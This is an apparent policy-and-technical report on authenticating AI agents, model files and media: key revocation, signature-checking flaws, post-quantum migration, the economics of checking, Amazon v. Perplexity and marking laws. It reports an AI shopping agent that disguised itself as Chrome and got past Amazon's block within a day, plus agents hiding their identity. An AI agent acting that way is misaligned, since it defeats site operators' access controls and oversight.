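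Short-lived certificates suit a website, which can fetch new ones automatically. They suit a camera less well, because it may spend weeks offline and its photographs must remain checkable for years. An independent time-stamp helps with such records. If a thief stole a key on June 1, verifiers can keep accepting signatures that a time-stamping authority or public log recorded in May and reject any recorded later. Without a trusted time, they must accept or reject all of the key's signatures, because the thief can put any date on a forgery.

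### A stolen key under Web Bot Auth

The draft by Meunier and Major for signed web requests defines no way to revoke a key. An operator whose key has leaked can only delete it from the list of keys on its website. The draft's example list carries an instruction to store it for up to 86,400 seconds (one day). A site that follows that instruction could keep accepting the leaked key for up to a day after the operator deletes it.

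1. On Monday at 09:00:00 the site fetches the operator's list, which still contains the stolen key.
2. At 09:00:01 the operator deletes the key.
3. Until 09:00:00 on Tuesday the site uses its stored copy, so the thief's requests pass for 86,399 seconds after the deletion.
4. The site then fetches the list again, finds the key gone and stops accepting it.

If sites' fetches of the list are spread evenly over the day, the average delay is about 12 hours. An operator that sets the storage time to an hour cuts the longest delay to an hour, but each site then fetches the list up to 24 times a day instead of once.

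The delay grows if the fetch fails. Under the draft, sites are to keep their stored keys in that case, because otherwise a brief outage at the operator would cancel its keys everywhere at once. This rule makes sense for accidental failures, but it also lets a thief who can take the operator's website offline keep using the stolen key. The example key expires 30 days after its start date, which would limit how long this works at sites that enforce the expiry. At sites that get their keys from a list compiled by someone else, the delay also depends on how often that list is updated.

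Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster than the stored list. This is true against a thief who has copied a signature, but not against one who has the private key, because he can set the dates himself and sign a new request every minute.

The operator may also be able to speed up the repair by signing with a replacement key. A site that receives a request signed with the new key won't find that key in its stored copy of the list and may fetch the list again. The new list omits the stolen key, and under the draft it replaces the old one, so a site that the real agent visits every few minutes could drop the stolen key within minutes. Sites that the agent never visits, which a thief might well prefer, would keep the stolen key for the full day.

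### Flaws in the checking software

A verifier can have the right key and still accept a forgery if its software checks signatures incorrectly. AI systems have begun to find such flaws. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC* describes one that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library used in many embedded devices. The flaw was in the check for ECCSI signatures, which contain two numbers that must lie within a certain range. The software never tested the range, so a forger without a key could choose values outside it that made the final comparison succeed for any message. Calif, a security research firm, reported the flaw to wolfSSL's maintainers. The model, the firm and the maintainers all rated it highly severe.

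The practical harm was probably limited, since ECCSI is a specialised scheme and none of the signing formats for models, media or web requests relies on it. One disclosure is also little evidence of how often AI systems find such flaws, or of whether forgers have found others with the same tools. But it does show that a model can find a mistake that lets anyone forge signatures in an otherwise sound scheme.

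Another wolfSSL flaw from spring 2026 is more useful for measuring repair time. It affected ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme that many website certificates use. An ECDSA signature covers a digest of the certificate. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) records that wolfSSL accepted digests that were too short. Each missing bit halves the work of finding a false certificate that matches the digest.

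Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) reports that wolfSSL reserved the flaw's CVE number on March 30. According to the security company Aviatrix, wolfSSL released a corrected version on April 8, so the repair took at least nine days. The public record of the flaw followed on April 9. The flaw affects versions from 3.12.0 onward, which wolfSSL released in August 2017, so devices with the vulnerable settings could have accepted weak certificates for more than eight years before anyone announced the problem. As of April 21, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation, though victims of a well-made false certificate would have little reason to report an attack.

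The flaw appeared only if the device's maker had also enabled EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519) or ML-DSA (a new scheme designed to resist quantum computers). Support for the newer schemes exposed a gap in the check for the older one. Adding a new signature scheme to any verifier carries some risk of exposing a similar gap.

### Four kinds of repair

| Repair | Case | Noticing | Publishing a repair | Uptake | Slowest step |
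|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a key | Nikon's camera certificates | 8 days after the firmware of August 27, 2025 | Service suspended on September 5, certificates revoked by November | A certified tool still accepted a forgery in 2026 | Uptake |
| Patch software | wolfSSL's certificate check | More than 8 years | At least 9 days, to April 8, 2026 | Up to each device's maker; no figures | Noticing |
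| Adjust or retrain a detector | Google's SynthID | Reverse-engineering claim in April 2026, detector opened to everyone on October 7, false readings reported that month | After Full Fact contacted Google | Immediate, because Google runs the detector | Noticing |
| Replace hardware | Intel servers open to TEE.fail | Attack disclosed on October 28, 2025 | None possible for existing chips | Each owner has to buy new servers | Publishing, since no repair exists |

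The SynthID row may not be a case of forgery, because the repair corrected false readings on apparently genuine pictures and nobody has shown that a forger caused them. It still shows how a central detector is repaired. Google changed one program, and everyone who checked a picture afterwards got the new result. The camera certificate repair had to reach every copy of every checking tool, including tools that Nikon did not write.

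Replacing the certificates alone would not have fixed the Z6III. Nikon also had to repair the overlay function, because the camera would otherwise have signed overlaid pictures with its new key.

When hardware turns out to be flawed, a verifier can change its own rule to accept only processors that a known cloud company has endorsed, without waiting for the chip maker. This takes about as long as a software patch, but it also shuts out honest operators who run vulnerable servers at home.

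### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could break most of the signatures in use for AI agents, models and media. Using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, it could compute the private key from the public key in Ed25519, RSA and ECDSA. A forger could therefore fake signatures using only the public key, however well the signer had protected the private one.

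No such machine is known to exist. In the memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the director of the US Office of Management and Budget expects that one may appear in the coming decade and warns that it could impersonate "devices, systems, and people" (Vought, 2026).

The danger from quantum computers depends on how long a signature has to last. A signed web request that expires in five minutes is safe unless the forger has a quantum computer that day. But people may still need to check the signature on a model's manifest or a news photograph in 2040. A forger with a quantum computer could then recover the developer's 2026 key and sign an altered model with a 2026 date. A time-stamp or log entry might not expose the fraud, because the time-stamping authority and the log also sign with keys that the computer could recover.

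Hashes are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, still regards its approved methods without public keys as sufficient if they offer at least 128 bits of security. Anyone who saved a copy of a log's root digest in 2026 could therefore still prove what the log contained then. An archive could also hash all its old records into one Merkle tree and have the root time-stamped with a quantum-resistant signature before quantum computers can forge today's signatures. That one signature would protect millions of records.

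#### Deadlines

The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (June 22, 2026) gives US agencies until the end of 2031 to switch their most important systems to signatures that resist quantum computers. They have to replace encryption a year earlier, because an enemy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, but can't forge signatures until a quantum computer powerful enough to break them exists.

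NIST's final report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), sets a two-stage schedule, which MeriTalk describes in *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. After 2030 the old schemes are "deprecated", meaning that people may use them at their own risk. After 2035 they are "disallowed", meaning that nobody may use them for protection under NIST's standards. The 2024 draft applied the 2030 date to signatures with 112 bits of security, and Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the final version extends it to every approved key size. The 2030 date now also covers Ed25519, which has about 128 bits of security.

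| Issued by | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Signatures on US agencies' most important systems | December 31, 2031 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Agencies' remaining systems | 2035 |
| NIST | RSA and elliptic-curve signatures | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Software and firmware signing for national security systems | 2030 |
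| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Highest-priority systems, then all others | 2031, then 2035 |
| European Union | High-risk uses | December 31, 2030 |

The last three rows come from Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline*. The US dates bind federal agencies, so they would affect an AI company mainly as a supplier. The executive order calls for a rule that would require covered contractors to follow NIST's standards, including the quantum-resistant ones, by the end of 2030.

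Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Signatures* reports that on December 2, 2026, the NSA told the owners of national security systems "to immediately accelerate" the change, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, supported the call the next day. The notice also flagged every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, so Ed25519 would need to be replaced. The article promotes a signing product, which is a reason to discount its urgency somewhat. It acknowledges that the US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", that nobody has officially disclosed the discoveries, and that there is no public proof that anyone has broken RSA or elliptic-curve signatures.

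#### Larger signatures

The main replacement is ML-DSA, whose security rests on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. Its signatures are much larger than Ed25519's. The byte counts in the table come from Regenscheid (2026), a NIST presentation, except for the 64 bytes of an Ed25519 signature.

| Scheme | Signature | As text in a web request |
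|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 88 characters |
| RSA-3072 | 384 bytes | 512 characters |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 3,228 characters |

A 2,420-byte signature adds little to a model's weights or a photograph of several megabytes, but it matters on a web request. A site that receives a million signed requests a day would receive about 3.1 GB more data. Apache, a common web server, by default refuses a header line longer than about 8,000 characters, so a request with three such signatures would fail. The size also makes it more tempting to reuse one signature for many requests, which helps a thief who replays a copy.

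#### Who has changed

Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, reports that MITRE, a US research organisation, found that products with quantum-resistant key exchange were already shipping but quantum-resistant signatures were lagging.

The methods for authenticating AI fit that description. Sigstore's model-signing software used elliptic-curve keys in 2025, and that year's C2PA standard permitted only RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. The examples in the September 2026 Web Bot Auth draft use RSA and Ed25519, and the draft allows only algorithms on the official register for signed web messages. Vought's memorandum asks agencies to move device attestation, which often relies on a TPM chip, to the new algorithms. If a chip's firmware cannot support them, the hardware has to be replaced, which is the slowest kind of repair.

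While changing from an old signature algorithm to a new one, signers can use a hybrid scheme, which signs the same data with both. The verifier must accept both signatures before it accepts the data, so a forger has to break both algorithms. If the verifier accepts data with only one valid signature, a forger needs to break only the weaker algorithm.

For the same reason, the exposure window closes only when verifiers stop accepting the developer's old key. Until then, a forger with a quantum computer can sign with that key, even if the developer has started signing with ML-DSA.

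### Whether forgers adapt faster

The camera forgery, the attestation attacks and the watermark forgeries were all the work of researchers who published their findings. They show how quickly a forgery becomes possible, but not how quickly criminals adopt it or respond to a repair. In the camera case, Horshack needed eight days to get a false picture signed, and the checking tools had still not caught up a year later. This seems to support the common claim that forgers adapt faster than defenders can repair, as does the fact that a repair has to reach every verifier while a forger has to succeed only once.

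Improving AI could widen the gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete by how long a human expert would need. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and another simulation that no model had finished before in 3 of 10.

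Standards change more slowly. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a list of publications that the agency keeps current, dates its first report on the subject to April 2016 and the new signature standards to August 2024. The draft transition report appeared in November 2024 and the final one in October 2026, about 23 months later. If the 4.7-month trend held throughout, the tasks that models could complete grew about 32-fold while NIST revised the report. Under the older 8-month estimate, they grew about eightfold. The standards must then be installed, which took 10 to 20 years in past transitions, according to MeriTalk.

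These figures, from AISI's tasks, measure skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into web applications. None of the tasks involves forging a signature, a watermark or a provenance record. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and only six tasks take a human eight hours or more. The skills would help someone look for a flaw in verification software or a way to steal a key, but not break Ed25519 itself. People who look for flaws in order to fix them can use the same skills, as with wolfSSL.

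Not all repairs move at NIST's pace. C2PA issued two versions of its standard within about three months in 2026, although the second did not fix several known problems. Some defences also shorten the window of vulnerability without waiting for a standard.

- Automatic repair removes most of the uptake step. Google's daily scans for orphaned models, for example, protect its cloud customers without any action on their part.
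- Short-lived keys reduce what a thief can steal. Sigstore's signing program discards its private key after one signature, so a burglar who copies the developer's disk a week later finds no signing key. The burglar has to take over the developer's login instead.
- Public logs shorten the noticing step, provided that someone reads them. In September 2015 a certificate authority owned by Symantec issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the public certificate logs and announced it within four days. The certificate was valid for a single day, and Google added its key to a list of blocked keys that its Chrome browser downloads automatically.

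The Symantec case combined all three defences, and Google owned both the name at risk and the browser that checked it. If someone misuses a small developer's name in Sigstore's log, the developer can read the log as easily as Google could, but has no browser through which to push a repair to people who downloaded the false model.

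## Who gains from forging and who pays for checking

Google watches the public certificate logs because a false certificate for google.com could harm it badly. A small developer has less to lose and less to spend, and may reasonably decide not to watch them. Many other checks go unused for similar reasons.

For a forger, an attempt pays when

p·G > C + q·F,

where p is the chance that the verifier accepts the forgery, G is the gain if that happens, C is the cost of the attempt, and q·F is the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the punishment). For a verifier, a check pays when

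f·d·L > c + (1 − f)·a·V.

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, where f is the share of items that are forged, d is the share of forgeries that the check catches, and L is the loss from accepting a forgery. On the right, c is the cost of checking one item, a is the share of genuine items that the check wrongly rejects, and V is the value lost with each wrong rejection.

Turning away genuine visitors can cost a shop more than the check itself. Suppose 5% of the visitors using a certain agent's name are impostors, each impostor costs the shop 10 cents, and a check that catches 90% of them costs a hundredth of a cent per visitor. The check prevents 0.45 cents of losses per visitor. If it also turns away 2% of genuine visitors, each worth 50 cents, those mistakes cost 0.95 cents per visitor. The shop gains only if the check turns away less than about 0.9% of genuine visitors.

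The two conditions also affect each other. When most verifiers check, p falls and forgers give up. Forgeries then become rare, so each verifier has less reason to keep checking. Automatic checks, like those in a web browser, are more likely to continue because nobody has to decide each time whether they are worth the effort.

### A provider that swaps one request in ten

Suppose a provider's advertised model costs $10 per million tokens to run and a substitute costs $2. If the provider sends 10% of its traffic to the substitute, it saves

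0.1 × ($10 − $2) = $0.80 per million tokens.

At a billion tokens a day, that is $800 a day, or $24,000 in 30 days.

If customers lose about as much as the provider saves, someone who buys 10 million tokens a month loses $8 a month. An audit of 200 requests with 500-token answers costs about $1 in tokens, but someone also has to run the genuine model for comparison and interpret the result. An hour of an engineer's time could cost as much as this customer loses in a year. A customer who buys a billion tokens a month loses $800 a month and has a much better reason to check.

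An outside auditor could test the provider on behalf of all its customers. Suppose the auditor runs one test a month that catches 10% substitution 69% of the time, as API-TAIL did in one of its harder settings. If cheating gains the provider $24,000 a month, it becomes unprofitable when each failed audit costs the provider more than $24,000 / 0.69, or about $34,800, in fines or lost business. But the test may also flag an honest provider up to 6.9% of the time, which at that penalty would cost the provider an average of up to $2,400 a month.

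The auditor could instead run two tests a month and penalise only providers that fail both. The penalty would then have to be about $50,400, but an honest provider's average cost would fall to $240. These figures assume the two results are independent, but an honest provider with unusual settings would probably fail both. No penalty deters a provider whose substitute the test cannot detect, as happened with the older Qwen model.

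Stronger evidence costs a customer more than this kind of cheating does. Attested hardware can add up to 30% to computing time, or about $3 per million tokens here, and Solberg's proofs cost about $16 per million for a model that is probably much smaller. A customer worried about losing $0.80 would buy neither. Under full substitution, the customer loses $8 per million tokens, which could justify buying attestation but not a proof.

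### Who pays for each check

| Who pays | What for | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Signing files, marking outputs, attested hardware or proofs | Customers, and strangers who later come across the output |
| Platforms | Preserving records when they resize media, reading marks, showing labels | Viewers, and photographers whose work others call fake |
| Websites | Checking agents' signatures, losing wrongly rejected visitors | The websites, and honest operators whose names forgers use |
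| Agent operators | Protecting keys and signing requests | Websites, and the operators too if sites treat signed agents better |
| Camera makers | Secure key storage, certification, replacing bad certificates | Newsrooms and their readers |
| Users | Time spent approving actions and checking marks, some privacy | Shops and banks, and the users themselves |

Websites have the strongest reason to pay for checking, because they bear the losses when a false agent steals data or places a fraudulent order. Model providers and camera makers have weaker reasons, since much of the benefit goes to people who never pay them. Camera makers can recover some of the cost from newsrooms and professionals, as Sony does with its annual licence.

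Google has also found customers for detection. In May 2026 it introduced a paid service on Google Cloud that identifies AI-generated media from its own and other widely used models. FutureFive's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026) lists insurance fraud prevention as one use. An insurer that pays a claim based on a faked photograph of a damaged car loses the full amount, so it can justify a much more expensive check than a social media user can.

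Agent operators are in the most awkward position, because identifying an agent can get it blocked. Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, which includes an Assistant that can shop on a website for the user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of its site, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, a summary of the case by the law firm Cooley.

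Amazon's lawyer gave the company's account of how the dispute began in a letter to Perplexity on October 31, 2025. In the letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) writes that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

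In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's Assistant in its online store, identified as Google's Chrome browser. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* covers what happened next, according to Amazon's complaint.

1. On August 4 Amazon told Perplexity that it was not permitted to use the agent in the store. Perplexity's chief business officer replied that Comet was not "agentic".
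2. On August 19 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts.
3. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Assistant falsely identified itself as "Chrome", but this is weaker evidence of bad intent than the scanners' use of "ClaudeBot". Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, explains that websites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so two other browsers built on Chrome's code, Vivaldi and Brave, often use its name. The text Chrome sends to identify itself also mentions Mozilla and Safari for historical reasons. However, Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a name that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, so the disguise did more than keep features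 working.

#### The injunction and the appeal

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in Northern California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and to delete the customer data they had collected there. She found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In her view, a customer's permission did not authorise an agent that Amazon had refused. Perplexity appealed the next day, and stays during the appeal kept the order from ever taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

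On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes the facts the decision depended on.

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers send back instructions for using the site.
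3. The user's computer carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts read its unclear parts in the defendant's favour, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable. They also found the evidence of harm to Amazon weak. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

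The decision covers only the two hacking laws and this way of building an agent. A more independent agent, or one whose maker's servers contact the site directly, might lead to a different result. Amazon can still sue for breach of contract.

The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity's position in court, says the result is correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Amazon's lawyer had argued that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity, so the user could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could run a smaller model on the user's computer, and the agent would then work without the connection. But the post points out that a company could use a customer's browser to send requests the customer never asked for. So the route traffic takes is poor evidence of who controls it.

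The ruling may make agents harder to authenticate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents use. Companies that follow this advice will run agents through customers' computers and cannot safely store a shared signing key there.

#### After the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the block on Perplexity AI (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On December 1, a judge dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal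 Bid*).

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on September 20. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, so an agent that hides its identity can still be blocked.

#### What each side wants

Amazon says it needs to know which visitors are agents so that it can protect customers' accounts, which prompt injection does put at risk. It also complains that agents may miss the best price and do not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Tracking Comet and building barriers against it also cost Amazon money.

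Amazon also has a commercial interest, because companies pay it to show their products near the top of search results and an agent can ignore those advertisements. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to a Law360 summary. Perplexity gains if people shop through its browser instead of Amazon's pages.

These interests explain why an honest agent may not want to declare itself. In August 2025 Amazon changed its robots.txt file to restrict agents and crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. If a site admitted 30% of declared agents and 80% of undeclared ones, an operator would gain by declaring its agent only if each admitted visit became at least 2.7 times as valuable, for example through faster service for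 signed agents. Manus, the agent that Cloudflare's free controls stopped, was probably blocked because it identified itself.

The appeals court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its user terms, so users could bear the legal risk. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people could face lawsuits if they do not check whether each site permits their software. He also asks why the law should not support Amazon's clearly stated wishes, and expects no easy answer.

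### Why marks and records spread slowly

A company that watermarks its AI output pays for the system and risks losing customers who want unmarked pictures to competitors that don't watermark, while other people get most of the benefit. Susser and colleagues note that neither providers nor users will accept a watermark that noticeably lowers quality. The best current methods largely avoid that problem, but companies still have an incentive to wait for others to adopt watermarking first.

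Provenance records for media depend on several industries acting together. Camera makers gain little from signing photographs if social networks strip the records, and networks gain little from displaying records that few photographs carry. A survey cited by Nemecek and colleagues found that most AI image generators lacked adequate watermarks, and many platforms still strip C2PA records.

On May 19, 2026, Google announced that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs had agreed to use its SynthID watermark, joining NVIDIA, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026). A verifier who suspects a picture usually does not know which generator made it, so one detector that covers several large companies is far more useful than one that covers only Google. Each new participant also saves the cost of developing its own watermark,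 but then depends on a competitor's technology.

Google, which already signed provenance records for photographs on the Pixel 10, extended signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. Its Gemini app began checking C2PA provenance records, and Search and Chrome are due to follow. Meta confirmed that it would label camera-captured media on Instagram, which gives photographers some visible benefit from a signed record.

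Google also moved checks into products people already use. By May, people had used SynthID verification in the Gemini app 50 million times. This lowers c, the verifier's cost, almost to zero, but it doesn't raise d for pictures from open models, because someone who runs such a model can usually leave out the marking step. As more people trust the mark, forgers also gain more by putting it on genuine pictures.

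### What the marking laws require

Three large jurisdictions now require AI outputs to be marked instead of relying on companies to do it voluntarily. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form since August 2, 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that summer, gave systems already on the market until December 2. Susser and colleagues note that the Act leaves several broad exceptions, including one for content that a person has reviewed.

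A voluntary EU code of practice explains how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked providers to combine several methods, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single method is enough.

The Trump administration revoked the 2023 federal order that had told US agencies to develop labelling standards, so labelling duties in the US come from the states. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in pictures, video and sound and to offer a free detection tool. China's rules require visible labels in many cases and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and they require platforms to check for them.

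| Place | In force | Who has duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | August 2, 2026; December 2 for older systems | Providers of AI generators; organisations and professionals that publish deepfakes | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California | August 2, 2026; large platforms from January 1, 2027; makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028 | Large AI generators first, then the others | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |
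| China | September 1, 2025 | AI services, platforms and users who post AI content | No fixed fine in the labelling rules; regulators punish violations under other laws |

The EU and California rules mainly reach companies that regulators can find. The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes would cover a political consultant who publishes a false video, but the Act exempts people acting for personal, non-professional purposes. Neither law's marking duty forbids copying a genuine watermark onto a real photograph. Other laws, such as fraud laws, may apply if someone can identify the forger.

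China's rules go further and forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, or to supply tools for doing so. This adds a penalty F to the forger's condition, but q, the chance of punishment, stays low for a forger who works anonymously or from abroad.

The laws mostly remove the disadvantage of being the first to mark output, since an honest provider no longer loses customers by doing so if its large competitors have to do the same. But someone who wants unmarked pictures can still use an open model at home.

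### The gain from doubt

A person caught by a genuine recording can claim that AI made it. Researchers call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. In the forger's condition, C is almost zero because the claim takes no skill or equipment, and G can be saving a career or winning a court case, so even a small p is enough. The false heatmaps over Kouchari's photographs of Tehran worked the same way, but took a little more effort to make the doubt look scientific.

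Better evidence can lower p. If a reporter's camera signed the recording and a time-stamping authority stamped it that day, the accused has to explain how a forger got a signed file. The Z6III forgery makes that easier to explain, so a newsroom would also want the original file and a second witness. The absence of an AI watermark lowers p much less than a signed and time-stamped recording does.

Wider use of signed records would protect the recordings that carry them but make those without them more suspect. Suppose 1% of the pictures sent to a newsroom are forgeries, none with a valid record. If 10% of genuine pictures carry records, a picture without one has about a 1.1% chance of being forged. If 95% carry them, the chance rises to about 17%, although the newsroom receives no more forgeries. The genuine pictures without records would come mostly from people with older phones or people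 whose platforms stripped the record.

Susser and colleagues argue that a platform would have to treat every missing record as suspicious to deter people from deliberately removing records. This works only if nearly all genuine media carry a record. Until then, the rule would help anyone who wants to dismiss a real recording from an ordinary witness.

### Privacy and anonymity

Requiring identification everywhere would burden people who have done nothing wrong. C2PA's core standard leaves out photographers' names, but a certificate unique to one camera could still link a photographer's anonymous pictures to those published under their name.

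Keys that authenticate web requests can also expose private information. A site learns nothing private from a key that identifies a company's crawler, but if the key belongs to one person's agent, any site can recognise that person on every visit. Sites that compare keys could link someone's medical searches to their shopping. A delegation credential can reveal still more, such as the user's name and spending limit.

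Cryptography can let a site check visitors without identifying them. With a blind signature, an issuer signs a token without seeing its contents. The holder can later show the token to a site, which learns that a trusted issuer approved the visitor but not which visitor it was. An abusive visitor is then harder to block, because the site cannot recognise them next time. The site can limit the abuse without identifying anyone by accepting each token only once.

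Attestation could also limit which software people use. If a site required every browser to prove what it was running, the site could refuse browsers with ad blockers as easily as it refuses shopping agents. Educated Guesswork objects to Web Environment Integrity, a mechanism of this kind, for this reason, and argues that people who use assistive technology should not need a site's permission to browse. A site could protect its riskiest actions by asking for proof of authorisation only at the checkout and leaving its other pages open to unidentified visitors.
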